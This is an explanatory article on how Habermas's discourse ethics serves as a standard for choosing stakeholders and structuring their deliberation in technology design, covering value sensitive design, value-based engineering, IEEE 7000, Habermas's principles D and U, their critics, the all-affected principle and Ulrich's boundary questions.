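# Habermas's Discourse Ethics as a Standard for Choosing Stakeholders and Deliberating with Them in Technology Design

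## Discourse ethics and how it entered technology design

Discourse ethics holds that a moral rule is right if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free and equal argument, and that nobody can settle this by reasoning on their own. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed the theory in the 1980s, building partly on the work of his colleague Karl-Otto Apel. He had morality, law and democracy in mind rather than products. Information systems researchers have since applied the theory to the narrower task of deciding whom a technology project should consult, and how those people should argue with each other and with the company. The originators of value-based engineering (VBE), an engineering method, now cite Habermas on both questions.

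Habermas (1929–2026) grew up in Nazi Germany and came to Frankfurt in the 1950s as an assistant to the philosopher Theodor Adorno. He became the best-known member of the second generation of the Frankfurt School, the circle of social critics around the city's Institute for Social Research. He published his main work, *The Theory of Communicative Action*, in 1981 and set out discourse ethics in essays from 1983 onward.

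Discourse ethics starts from Kant, who asked each person to test a rule of conduct by considering whether they could will it as a law for everyone. A person can apply Kant's test alone, but Habermas's version requires discussion. On his view, a rule passes only if all those affected could approve it as participants in a discussion where each can explain what the rule would do to them and hear the reply. Mingers and Walsham (2010), in *Towards Ethical Information Systems*, stress that Habermas wanted such debates to take place and did not mean them as a thought experiment. They also note that the theory is entirely procedural, meaning that it offers a way of agreeing on moral rules without specifying what those rules are.

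An engineer who imagines how an elderly patient would feel about a video consultation is doing roughly what Kant called for. Under discourse ethics, the engineer has to ask the patient, who must be free to object.

### Habermas's vocabulary

Habermas distinguishes two ways people get others to act with them. In communicative action, they coordinate through mutual understanding. One person makes a claim, the other may ask for reasons, and they act together because the reasons convinced them both. In strategic action, a person tries to get their way by influencing the other, for example with money, threats or concealment. Suppose a health company wants to record video calls between doctors and patients. It acts communicatively if it tells a patients' association why, answers the objections and is ready to drop the plan. It acts strategically if it conceals a plan to sell the recordings, or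 hints that a donation depends on the association's support. An observer might not be able to tell the two meetings apart, though strategic action can also be open, as in bargaining over a price. Habermas regards communicative action as more basic because, as Mingers and Walsham explain, even a deceiver first has to make the other person understand.

Habermas also separates norms from values. A norm binds everyone equally and is either valid or invalid. A value expresses what a person or community prefers or finds good, and people can hold it more or less strongly and rank it against other values. For example, privacy is a value, while the rule that hospitals must not sell patients' records without consent is a norm.

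VBE uses "norm" and "value" in a different sense. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) describe norms as a particular culture's idea of acceptable conduct, which people in power can abuse, and treat values as the more fundamental concept. Values in their account do not depend on anyone's preference. They write that privacy remains a value even if a chief executive thinks it outdated, and that people become aware of it through feeling. This account comes from the philosopher Max Scheler's "material" ethics of values, and it is hard to reconcile with Habermas's view of what dialogue is for. As Mingers and Walsham read Habermas, agreement in a discussion of facts only signals that people take a statement to be true, whereas agreement in a moral discussion is what justifies the norm. Scheler's values are more like facts in this respect, so a VBE workshop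 that ends in disagreement may still have discovered many values, while a Habermasian discourse that ends in disagreement has not justified any norm.

### Stakeholders and the three design frameworks

Design researchers usually speak of stakeholders where Habermas speaks of those affected. Direct stakeholders use or buy the system, while indirect stakeholders rarely or never use it but are still affected by it. Spiekermann and Winkler take these terms from earlier design research and illustrate them with a telemedicine start-up, for which the analysis listed 20 stakeholders. Students who might want a sick note on the day of an exam counted as direct, while young doctors who did not yet have the reputation to earn a good rating on the platform counted as indirect. The distinction is not always clear, since the same list includes elderly people without internet access among the direct stakeholders,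 although they could hardly use the service.

"Stakeholder" is also a broader term than "affected". The definition that Spiekermann and Winkler adopt from engineering standards covers anyone who can affect the system, including investors and regulators whom the product may never affect. Habermas's principle gives people a say because a norm has consequences for them, and it gives no extra say to people with power over the project.

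Value sensitive design (VSD), which the American researcher Batya Friedman and colleagues began in the 1990s, is the oldest of the frameworks and the source of the distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders. It starts with a technology, the setting in which people will use it, and the values at stake. Researchers and designers conduct three kinds of study that inform each other. Conceptual studies clarify which values and stakeholders matter, empirical studies look at how people experience the technology in use, and technical studies examine which values a design supports or hinders. Together they produce an account of the relevant values, along with design features that respond to them. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, credit VSD with more than 200 case studies but complain that it never gave companies a fixed sequence of steps.

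VBE is their answer to that complaint. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, first sketched it in a 2016 book. A project begins with a product idea, a rough description of how the product will operate, and a list of stakeholders. The project team and stakeholder representatives then imagine the product in very widespread use and ask three questions. The utilitarian question concerns benefits and harms, the virtue ethics question concerns the product's effect on people's character, and the duty ethics question concerns principles too important to give up. A specialist called the Value Lead guides the work and mediates between engineers, managers and stakeholders, but is not "the person in charge of ethics".

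The team groups the answers into clusters around core values and fills the gaps from law and philosophy. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the clusters, though Spiekermann (2023), in *The 10 Principles of Value-based Engineering*, gives top management the main role. The team then turns the values into engineering requirements. If privacy is a core value and informed consent is one aspect of it, for example, the team requires that users receive information they can find immediately and understand without training. It then identifies what could defeat that requirement and adds technical or organizational measures against each threat. A document called the Value Register records the chain from value to measure, and a short public statement sets out the core values the company has chosen.

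IEEE 7000 standardizes much of this. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, started the project in 2016 and approved the text on 16 June 2021. The approved text was the seventh draft, and according to *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, the working group had replied to over a thousand comments in three ballots. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the standard in 2022. The ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) edition contains five processes: exploring the concept and context, eliciting and ranking values, defining ethical requirements, designing against risks, and managing transparency. Companies use the standard voluntarily. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group and the main author of its first drafts, and Till Winkler was a member, which helps explain the overlap with VBE.

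### From participatory design to value-based engineering

Habermas's ideas reached technology design well before any of these frameworks cited him. They came in through participatory design, in which future users help to design the systems they will work with. This tradition grew out of Scandinavian efforts at workplace democracy, and a chapter by Maja van der Velden and Christina Mörtberg, summarized by Delft Design for Values, lists equalizing power relations and democratic practice among the tradition's guiding principles. But people who practised participatory design found it hard to say where its moral authority came from. Spaul addressed this difficulty in *Participatory design, communicative reason and discourse ethics*, apparently written in the mid-1990s, since it describes collections from 1993 as recent. Spaul observed that most writing on participation dealt with how to organize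 it, and proposed Habermas's theory as the missing ethical and political basis. Spaul traced Habermas's influence to the Scandinavian movement itself and to 1980s research on computer support for group work, and also took seriously the communitarian and feminist critics who doubt that a democratic ideal can rest on universal reason.

Information systems research had its own tradition of using Habermas by then. Mingers had drawn attention to critical theory in 1980, and others argued for it as a foundation for the field over the next decade. Most of this work used Habermas's general theory of communication. For instance, one researcher built a system to support group meetings based on the ideal speech situation, Habermas's idea of a dialogue in which everyone takes part equally and the outcome depends only on which argument is better.

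Mingers and Walsham brought the moral theory to the field's mainstream with their 2010 article in *MIS Quarterly*. They slightly overstated the gap when they wrote that the field had not yet taken up discourse ethics. Spaul had already done so, and their own survey includes a 2004 study in which Unerman and Bennett used discourse ethics to examine a public web forum run by the oil company Shell. Unerman and Bennett concluded that many stakeholders using the forum were not honestly trying to reach mutual understanding about the company's responsibilities.

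Mingers and Walsham find three features of the theory useful to system designers. It requires discussion among the people a proposal may affect, pushes projects to involve as wide a range of stakeholders as possible, and distinguishes questions of justice for all from questions about what is good for one community or what simply works. They concede that the theory can look too abstract for a business to use directly, and that no real meeting will fully match the ideal speech situation. They propose using existing group methods, such as soft systems methodology, in which participants explore a messy problem by comparing their different views of it. The article provides little evidence, as they acknowledge. Its examples, which include open source software and the British identity card scheme, are illustrations rather than full case studies, so they show that the theory fits the questions designers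 face but not that a project team can follow it.

The same article mentions VSD and remarks that stakeholders' debates about the relative importance of values would be an obvious application for discourse ethics. Fahri Yetim, who had already used Habermas's ideas to design tools for group discussion, worked out that connection in detail in 2011, proposing discourse ethics as a remedy for gaps he saw in VSD.

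Discourse ethics entered VBE through Mingers and Walsham. In their 2020 article, Spiekermann and Winkler worry that hierarchies and hidden agendas will keep stakeholders from speaking openly. Citing Mingers and Walsham, they say stakeholders should take part equally, question claims, and freely express their attitudes, desires and needs. This is close to Mingers and Walsham's wording but omits their explicit rule against coercion. At this stage, VBE applies Habermas's ideas only to how stakeholders deliberate. To choose the stakeholders, Spiekermann and Winkler turn to VSD and to Werner Ulrich, a systems theorist who asked whose interests, power and knowledge are treated as relevant in a project.

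### The 2022 sentence and its status

Two years later, Spiekermann and Winkler broadened the claim, writing that the discourse between stakeholders, and also their selection, should meet requirements "such as those envisioned by Jürgen Habermas in his ...". The idea of discourse ethics as a standard for VBE depends on this one sentence.

It is a recommendation by two researchers, and a footnote says that the article does not necessarily represent the position of IEEE or of the working group. This is easy to miss because the sentence appears in a passage on eliciting values with IEEE 7000, between two descriptions of what the standard provides. The wording is also loose, since "such as" leaves room for other requirements of the same kind, which the article does not list.

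The reference is also odd. It leads to the first volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action*, which explains communicative and strategic action and what it means to argue with reasons. The book touches on the idea that a valid norm deserves the assent of everyone affected, but readers will learn much more from it about how to hold a dialogue than about who should take part. Habermas set out the principles of discourse ethics, which a project would need in order to decide whom to include, in essays he published later.

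If IEEE 7000 itself owes anything to Habermas, the debt does not show in its introduction or its table of contents, neither of which mentions him or discourse ethics. The three moral theories that Spiekermann and Winkler report as its tools for eliciting values are utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. What the introduction to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) does contain is a list of favourable conditions in the organization:

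- readiness to bring a wide group of stakeholders into the engineering work
- an open, transparent and inclusive project culture
- a commitment to quality
- dedication to ethical values at the top of the organization
- enough time and resources to define ethical requirements

Spiekermann and Winkler write that an organization "must" meet these conditions. The standard's introduction says only that a company can apply the standard "more easily" where such policies exist, and notes that the introduction is not part of the standard. The first two conditions bring a project closer to what Habermas asks for, since a closed project with a handful of friendly advisers would fail both. But a company could meet all five and still let its managers do most of the talking or make every decision itself.

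The standard comes closest to a Habermasian test in the first of seven criteria for ranking values, which Spiekermann and Winkler quote. This criterion is that stakeholders agree the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm. It requires actual agreement, which most consultation exercises do not, but it still falls short of discourse ethics. Stakeholders judge the product as a whole, and the criterion stands beside others that refer to the personal maxims of the organization's leaders and to its business mission. IEEE (2021) also refers only to "selected stakeholders", whereas Habermas requires the approval of all those affected.

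## What Habermas requires of a valid agreement

Habermas defines a valid agreement with two principles. The discourse principle (D) sets the condition that a valid norm must meet. The universalization principle (U) is the rule people use in a moral argument to test whether a norm meets that condition. He reworded both several times between 1983 and the late 1990s, and some of the changes matter when applying them.

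### The discourse principle

The best-known wording of D comes from Habermas's 1983 essay collection. Yetim (2011), in *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, quotes the English translation, which says that a norm is valid only if it meets, "or could meet", with the approval of all those affected, as participants in a practical discourse (an argument about what people ought to do). Habermas's later wording in *Communicative Ethics* (1998), an extract from his book *The Inclusion of the Other*, requires only that the norm "could" meet with their approval.

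A company could abuse the word "could" in Habermas's definition of validity by claiming that patients would have agreed if anyone had invited them. Habermas's demand for actual debate rules this out, as Thomas McCarthy stresses in the introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990). People need a real discussion to find out whether a norm satisfies the definition. The word "could" also prevents the company from relying on the approval of tired or badly informed participants, because their approval does not make a norm valid if they would refuse once they had rested and read the contract.

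Under D, an agreement counts only if people reach it because the reasons convince them. Habermas calls this *Einverständnis* and distinguishes it from *Vereinbarung*, a contract that each side enters for its own advantage. A patients' association that accepts the recording of video consultations in exchange for free software has made such a contract. Bargains have a place in Habermas's wider theory, but they do not justify moral norms.

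Each person also keeps a right to say yes or no. Habermas (1988), in *Morality and Ethical Life*, calls consent without this freedom "merely factual". He adds that people must get beyond their self-centred view, which keeps the right from becoming a simple veto. A doctor who objects that a new rule would take an hour of her time each week has to present that loss to the others as a reason and weigh it against what the rule would do for them.

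Here Habermas disagrees with John Rawls, the American philosopher who proposed that people find fair rules by imagining that they do not know their own place in society. A designer can apply Rawls's test alone by asking which rules she would want if she might turn out to be the doctor, the patient or the investor. Habermas thinks this relies too much on imagination, which Kant could trust only because he assumed that people had fairly similar lives and interests.

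In *Between Facts and Norms*, his 1992 book on law and democracy, Habermas widened D to cover legal as well as moral norms. He later wrote that U specifies D only for morality, and that people could also specify it for lawmaking and legal argument. A company's product policy might therefore fall under D without being a moral norm, though Habermas did not write a version of the principle for companies.

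### The universalization principle, clause by clause

In the 1998 version of U, a norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects of its general observance for "the interests and ...". Suppose health companies propose a norm that a provider may record every video consultation for quality control unless the patient objects. Participants can examine this norm against each part of U.

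- "Foreseeable consequences and side effects" include things nobody intends. Patients might stop mentioning drug use or violence at home if they know that a recording exists. Effects that nobody could have foreseen do not count at this stage.
- "General observance" means that everyone follows the norm. If one start-up records its calls, a patient can go elsewhere, but if every provider does so, she has no unrecorded doctor left. VBE's exercise of imagining a product in very widespread use brings out similar effects, although it tests a product and U tests a rule.
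- "Interests and value-orientations" cover people's understanding of who they are as well as what they stand to gain or lose. The 1988 wording mentioned only interests. A patient might lose nothing through recording and still object because, in her community, no third person should witness a medical examination.
- "Each individual" rules out averaging. Better quality control for a million patients does not cancel the harm to a few hundred whom a leak would endanger, because those few hundred must be able to accept the norm as well.
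- "Jointly" means that participants take up one another's perspectives. Habermas expects more than empathy here, since people must be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others. Doctors who call reluctant patients "difficult" may have to give up the word.
- "Without coercion" means that reasons alone bring about the acceptance. A yes from a patient who would otherwise wait months for an appointment does not count.

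Few norms will pass this test. Habermas gives norms expressing human rights as an example of those that would. A project team could plausibly use U to test a rule about consent, but it would be unsuitable for choosing a camera angle or a subscription price.

### Rules of argument and validity claims

U presupposes a discussion in which people can actually say what a norm would do to them. For the rules of such a discussion, Habermas borrowed from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, whose 1978 essay on practical discourse Benhabib and Dallmayr (1990) reprinted in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy*. The online encyclopedia WordDisk lists the rules as conditions of an ideal speech situation. In substance they are:

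- Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
- No coercion, internal or external, may keep a speaker from using these rights.

Alexy's full list also includes rules of logic, such as not contradicting oneself, and a rule that speakers assert only what they believe. Internal coercion is easy to overlook. A patient who keeps quiet because she has learned to defer to doctors is internally coerced, even if every doctor in the room urges her to speak.

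By 1998, Habermas had reduced the conditions to four: no exclusion of anyone who could make a relevant contribution, equal opportunity to contribute, sincerity, and freedom from coercion. The people admitted under these conditions are not quite the same as the affected people whom D protects. For a system that records consultations, an independent security expert could make a relevant contribution even though she will never be recorded. A newborn may be recorded but cannot argue. Deciding who counts as affected is a separate practical problem for a project.

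Under these rules, participants question the claims that people raise whenever they speak seriously. In *Ethics and OR*, a paper on operational research, Mingers (2010) lists three: truth about the material world, rightness under the valid norms of the social world, and sincerity about the speaker's own intentions and beliefs. Suppose a company's representative tells patients that it deletes recordings after thirty days, that it is entitled to keep them that long, and that it has no plan to sell them. A technical audit can test the claim about deletion, and an argument about consent can test the claim of entitlement. The denial of any plan to sell is harder to check. Habermas thinks that argument cannot prove sincerity, and that people judge it by whether the speaker's later conduct fits the words. Even after a well-run meeting, patients would therefore need time and outside scrutiny to judge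 whether the company's denial was sincere.

### Three kinds of practical discourse

People who ask "what should we do?" may be asking different things. Habermas distinguishes three kinds of practical discourse, and the kind determines how widely a good answer applies.

| Discourse | What people want to know | Example | For whom the answer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Which means serve our goal, or which goals fit the values we accept? | How can we store recordings securely at low cost? | Those who share the goal or values |
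| Ethical | What is good for me, or for us? | How much should discretion matter at our clinic? | That person or community |
| Moral | What is equally good for all? | May providers record people who have not agreed? | Everyone |

"Ethical" is used more narrowly here than in ordinary English, where it would also cover the question about recording people without their agreement. Yetim explains that when reasons of different kinds conflict, moral reasons override ethical ones, which override pragmatic ones. Low storage costs therefore cannot justify a practice that fails the moral test.

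Yetim used the distinction to examine published VSD projects. The projects separated pragmatic questions from questions of value, but they did not separate ethical questions from moral ones. VSD's founders treat values such as privacy and autonomy as having moral standing whether or not any particular group upholds them, much as VBE does. Habermas thinks this kind of realism is hard to defend in societies where people disagree deeply about values.

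The confusion can mislead a project in two ways. If a clinic in Vienna decides that discretion is central to its identity, its designers might impose the same priority on a clinic in Lagos that has never discussed it. Or a majority at the Vienna clinic might value openness and conclude that it may record the minority, although a majority's view of the good life does not settle what it owes to others.

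Sorting the questions is not neutral either. McCarthy points out that people can consider the same situation from more than one of these perspectives. A manager who puts "how do we store the recordings?" on the agenda treats the moral question of whether to record at all as closed. Under Alexy's rules, any participant may reopen it.

### Justifying a norm and applying it

People who test a norm with U have typical cases in mind and cannot foresee every situation in which it will apply. Klaus Günther, a German legal philosopher, argued in a 1988 book that applying a norm therefore requires a separate discussion. Habermas adopted this idea and Günther's principle of appropriateness, under which participants consider all the relevant features of a case to decide which valid norm fits it.

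Suppose everyone has accepted two norms: doctors may not record patients without consent, and they must preserve information needed for a patient's treatment. A patient then loses consciousness during a video call. A recording of the last few minutes might help the ambulance crew, but she can no longer consent. Both norms are valid, and whichever one the participants set aside here remains valid for other cases. To decide which norm suits this situation, they have to consider everything relevant, including what the patient said earlier and who would see the recording.

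In Yetim's account, a project uses the principle of appropriateness when several valid norms compete, and the universalization principle (U) when no accepted norm exists yet. Many of the situations engineers call edge cases raise questions about how to apply norms. Stakeholders cannot settle these cases in an agreement reached before launch, so a project needs to continue the dialogue after launch to decide how its norms apply.

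### The argument for U and its critics

Habermas could have offered U as an attractive ideal and stopped there. In the 1980s he claimed more, namely that anyone who argues at all is already committed to it. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. People in all societies argue, and they have no substitute for argument as a way of settling disputes by reasons.
2. Someone who argues seriously wants to convince others. That person has to suppose that nobody relevant is missing, that everyone has an equal chance to speak, that speakers are sincere, and that only reasons decide.
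3. A sceptic who argues against these suppositions relies on them in doing so. Apel and Habermas call this a performative contradiction.
4. Anyone who knows what it means to justify a norm knows that a justified norm deserves acceptance from the people it governs.
5. If all concerned take part on equal terms, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests can win them over. Without deception or coercion, nothing else can tip the balance. The norms they accept will therefore be norms that pass U.

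Habermas illustrated the third step in 1983 with a group that claims to have convinced itself of a norm after silencing those who disagreed. The claim sounds wrong because silencing people is not a way of convincing anyone. The necessity involved is weak, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, because it rests on the empirical fact that people in modern societies have no workable alternative to communicating. Even a sceptic who refuses to debate philosophers has to make claims to others and answer theirs to get through life.

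In *Ethik und Dialog* (1986), Albrecht Wellmer, a former assistant of Habermas, criticized the derivation of moral duties from the rules of argument. He argued that duties that hold within an argument need not hold outside it. If I argue with you, I must not suppress your objections, but this duty does not determine whom I have to argue with, when I may stop, or how I must treat you afterwards. A company could follow the rules of argument perfectly in a workshop with twelve patients, and those rules would give it no duties to patients it had not invited.

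Habermas later granted much of this. He wrote that the presuppositions of argument are not normative in the moral sense. Open access to a discussion does not imply that norms bind everyone, and the ban on coercion covers only the exchange of arguments, not people's dealings elsewhere. He was answering the charge that his argument was circular because he had hidden a morality in the rules of argument and then derived it from them. The reply works, but it makes the fifth step harder, because a moral principle must now be derived partly from rules without moral content.

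Seyla Benhabib, a political philosopher sympathetic to the project, takes the opposite view. She thinks the rules do carry moral content, namely universal respect and an equal right to speak and be heard, and that defenders of discourse ethics should admit this. In *Situating the Self* (1992) she argues that D and the rules of argument are enough, and that U is redundant and only adds confusion about consequences. A design project that followed her would lose little in deciding whom to invite or how to conduct the discussion, but it would lose the explicit instruction to examine side effects on each person, probably the part of U that engineers can use most readily.

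Joseph Heath objects to the theory of language behind Habermas's argument. Habermas holds that to understand an utterance is to know what reasons would justify it, and his argument needs this to be true of claims about rightness as well as claims about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Heath's argument that it may be true only of claims to truth. A person can understand "you must not record patients" without knowing what would justify it. If Heath is right, speaking commits people to less than Habermas supposed. The encyclopedia adds that Habermas later treated rightness as only analogous to truth, without explaining the analogy. That explanation is indeed missing, but the analogy was not a late retreat, since Habermas had already used it in 1988.

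The 1998 text gives a weaker version of the argument. Habermas imagines people whose shared way of life has broken down but who still want to settle their conflicts by communication, without violence or even compromise. They try to agree on a common idea of the good life and fail. All they still share is the practice of deliberating, so they look to it for an impartial standard. U is at first "nothing more than a proposal arrived at abductively", meaning a reasonable guess at the rule that would make sense of their situation.

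A guess of this kind might reflect the culture of whoever makes it. In 1988 Habermas said he had to show that U was more than the prejudice of the "adult, white, well-educated, western male of today". In 1998 he still appealed to the presuppositions of argument to show this, but he combined them with a modest idea of what justifying a norm means and said the case also needed historical arguments about modern societies. He claimed only that these together make U plausible.

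The weaker version is probably enough for technology design, because a project team does not have to prove that U binds every rational being. A company that invites people to a dialogue implies that it wants to settle something by reasons, so it cannot consistently exclude or pressure those who accept. Wellmer's objection still holds for companies that never invite anyone. They would need some other motive to start a dialogue, such as a legal duty.

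### How close a real dialogue must come

No actual meeting satisfies all these conditions. Yetim lists freedom from coercion, unlimited time and the availability of all relevant information among the features of an ideal speech situation, and no project has unlimited time. Habermas acknowledged in 1983 that real discourses happen at particular times and places, among people with motives besides the search for truth, and that someone has to organize the topics and decide when to adjourn. Institutions must therefore offset these limits well enough for the discussion to approximate the ideal. In a design project, this might mean an independent chair, payment for lost working hours, or a right to see technical documents.

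Critics often call the ideal utopian. Apel answers them in an essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection by contrasting two ways of planning for people. Planners can predict how people will behave and manage them accordingly, or they can keep consulting them and seek their agreement. Apel concedes that planning by consultation looks utopian compared with social reality, but he points out that prediction is also flawed, because people react to predictions about themselves and so undermine those predictions. In user research, for example, a company that measures how many patients click "accept" learns what they will do but very little about whether they would approve of the rule.

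Neither Habermas nor Yetim says how close a real dialogue must come to meeting the conditions, so a critic can dismiss any meeting for falling short, and a company can call any meeting an approximation. The conditions are more useful for finding particular faults, such as an absent group or a withheld document, than for certifying that a dialogue was fair. This fits Habermas's 1988 remark that negative versions of the moral principle seemed a step in the right direction.

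Even a good agreement can be mistaken, since the people who reach it are fallible. Habermas describes moral insight as partly construction and partly discovery, so the contrast with Scheler's values is a little less sharp than it first appears. He also admits there is "no direct route" from consensus to action, because moral reasons are weak compared with other motives. A company's managers may sincerely accept that they should not record patients and still start recording them when revenue falls.

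### What a design project inherits

Yetim derives four requirements for a design method: it must identify those affected, separate the types of question, rely on dialogue and reflection, and resolve conflicts by moral principles. With the rest of Habermas's conditions, the list for a project becomes somewhat longer:

- a method for finding everyone whom a decision would affect, and real discussion with them
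- equal chances for participants to question claims, add new ones and state their needs
- protection against pressure from money, rank or habits of deference
- enough time, and access to the relevant information
- a separation of pragmatic, ethical and moral questions that participants may challenge
- an examination of what each proposed norm would do to each person if everyone followed it
- agreement from conviction on moral questions, which a majority vote or an incentive cannot replace
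- a way to discuss hard cases and reopen agreements after launch
- a binding commitment from the company to act on the result

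## Which stakeholders have to be included

To meet Habermas's conditions, a project team first has to turn "all those affected" into a list of people it can invite. Spiekermann and Winkler's account of VBE, written while IEEE 7000 was still in draft, gives a broad starting definition: stakeholders are individuals, groups and other entities that can affect a system, "be affected or perceive themselves to be affected by it". ERA's *Stakeholder*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, shows that the phrase about perception also appears in ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. Older engineering definitions were narrower. Those collected in SEBoK's *Stakeholder (glossary)*, part of a reference work on systems engineering, mostly require a right, share, claim or interest in the system.

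Suppose a patient believes that a clinic's software passes her records to insurers, and the clinic is sure that it doesn't. Because the broader definition counts perception, the clinic can't exclude her just because it is sure. It has to listen to her and answer her. However, Spiekermann and Winkler's definition also describes stakeholders' claims as "legitimate". Somebody has to judge which claims are, and if the clinic does so alone, it can still exclude her.

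The definition covers investors as well as patients, so a team applying the discourse principle (D) has to distinguish between them. *Stakeholder* (2026), by EFRAG, which drafts the EU's standards for company sustainability reports, separates "affected stakeholders" from investors, lenders and others who use the reports. A team could borrow this distinction and invite investors to contribute their knowledge, without treating their approval as a substitute for the patients' approval.

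Management researchers often choose stakeholders by salience, meaning the priority managers give to competing claims. In 1997 Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood attributed salience to a group's power over the firm and the legitimacy and urgency of its claim. A group with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power depends on someone more powerful to press it. Salience plausibly explains whom managers notice, but using it to decide whom to invite conflicts with the discourse principle (D), because it favours people who can already make themselves heard.

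*AI Sustainability in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, helps weaker groups by adding that vulnerability to a project's effects can also make a group salient. The project team describes the system and its data, then lists who might affect it or be affected by it, paying attention to the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, such as age and disability. The team considers the likely effects on each group before assessing salience. Team members also examine how their own education, income and background might limit what they notice, and they repeat the analysis as the project develops.

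The team does the first round internally, using planning documents and desk research, and its early estimate of the risks determines how much outside involvement it seeks. This is sensible for a low-risk system, such as one that sorts parking permits. But a team that overlooks a vulnerable group will probably also underestimate the risk, and so decide it needn't consult widely.

### Why the list has no natural end

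Yetim found that the published overview of value sensitive design gave no method for identifying stakeholders, and that the case studies didn't explain how their stakeholders were identified. One project, on software for simulating urban growth, counted all residents of the region and of nearby regions as indirect stakeholders. Yetim asks, "Where do you stop?" For example, a website designed for one country may have users in fifty others.

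Political theorists face the same difficulty with elections and call it the boundary problem. A people can't vote on who belongs to it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. One popular answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*).

Robert Goodin showed in 2007 how far the all-affected principle reaches. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz 2015) sets out his argument, which also applies to design projects. Suppose a telemedicine company can afford either sign-language interpreters or translation for patients who speak a foreign language.

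1. If the company chooses interpreters, the situation of deaf patients changes. If it chooses translation, the situation of foreign-language patients changes.
2. If only people whose situation actually changes may take part, the company can't know whom to invite until it has decided. The patients who lose out would have had no say at all.
3. The company should therefore invite everyone whom any of the options could affect.
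4. But it could have spent the same money on countless other things, so almost anyone might have gained from a different decision.

Goodin accepts the conclusion and thinks that, ideally, almost everybody on earth would have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it arises. Since this is impractical, he recommends looking for the closest feasible arrangement. Lagerspetz objects that people adopted the principle in order to draw boundaries, and they can't use an ideal without boundaries to decide where to draw one. The next-largest group isn't automatically second best either, because the reasons against consulting the whole world may also apply to a whole country. A company that can't reach everyone therefore can't assume that its own customers are a fair approximation.

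Lagerspetz distinguishes the all-affected principle from Habermas's principle D, which he reads as requiring only that people *could* accept a norm. This reading leaves out Habermas's demand for real discussion, so a project still has to find real people. The distinction matters when a project invites too many people. Lagerspetz imagines a million unaffected people outvoting a thousand affected ones. Goodin answers that people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out, but Lagerspetz replies that in practice they vote on prejudice or on how they would like others to live. A discourse isn't decided by counting votes, so extra participants do less harm there, although they take up time.

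A team still needs some way to decide whom to look for first. *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) asks whether the principle should cover people whose interests a decision actually, probably or possibly affects, and whether any interest is enough or only a significant one. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin suggests some rough measures based on how frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain people's dealings with each other are. He argues that living nearby only ever mattered because neighbours tend to rank higher on these measures, and that distance is now a poor guide to them. A company that recruits its test users from the city around its headquarters is still relying on distance. Frequency can also mislead because, as Goodin notes, a single meeting with an oncologist may matter more to someone than years of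 contact with a neighbour.

Designers can also start with people who are subject to a system's decisions, such as a patient whom the software refuses an appointment. These people are usually easier to identify in advance than those the system affects indirectly. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that being subject to a law is probably best treated as one way of being affected. On that view, the list of stakeholders would also have to include people affected in other ways.

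Habermas gives every participant the same right to speak and object. Lagerspetz observes that if interests are the basis for taking part, it's unclear why people with very different stakes should have equal rights. Under Habermas's rule, a team could use the size of people's stakes to decide whom to search for hardest, but not to decide who may speak longest. Since the effects of a design change as people use it, Yetim recommends letting users raise concerns through the finished system, so that people nobody thought of can still join.

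### Ulrich's twelve questions

Werner Ulrich, the systems theorist whom VBE cites on selecting stakeholders, published a method for examining such choices in 1983. He calls them boundary judgements, which are assumptions, often made without noticing, about which facts and whose concerns count. Becker, who has combined Ulrich's method with ordinary requirements engineering, writes in *Critical Systems Thinking and Design* that the hidden judgements matter most, such as who is entitled to speak on an issue and what counts as knowledge about it.

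Ulrich's method, boundary critique, consists of twelve questions. The version in Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, arranges them under four headings:

- Motivation: Who benefits from the system? What is its purpose? What is the measure of improvement?
- Power: Who makes the decisions? Which resources and other conditions of success do they control? Which conditions are outside their control?
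- Knowledge: Who counts as an expert? What expertise does the project draw on? What is supposed to guarantee success?
- Legitimation: Who speaks for people whom the system harms but who are not involved? What chance do those people have to express their interests and free themselves from the project's way of seeing things? What room is there for reconciling different worldviews?

The team answers each question twice, once for what *is* the case and once for what *ought* to be. If a company answers that its managers are the experts but that nurses ought to be, it has found that it should invite nurses. The team can take the questions in any order, though Ulrich and Reynolds suggest that beginners start with the beneficiaries. They also find that many people answer the "ought" questions more easily. According to Yetim, a small group can answer the questions in reasonable detail in half a day,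 while a project with a wider range of stakeholders needs interviews and several workshops.

The first nine questions concern people involved in the project, and the last three concern people affected but not involved. Ulrich gives the second group a "witness" to represent their interests. Habermas wants these people to join the discussion themselves, so a witness falls short of his standard, but it does force a team to notice them.

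People outside a project can also use the questions. In *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, Ulrich says he wants to strengthen the critical competence of ordinary people as well as professionals. *Emancipatory boundary critique*, a guide from the Swiss research network td-net, repeats his example of someone responding to a plan for a new farming method. This person doubts that everyone in the region has the means and skills to adopt the method, and asks whether the plan will serve only those who do. The objection challenges the planners' answer to the question of who benefits, and raising it takes no technical knowledge.

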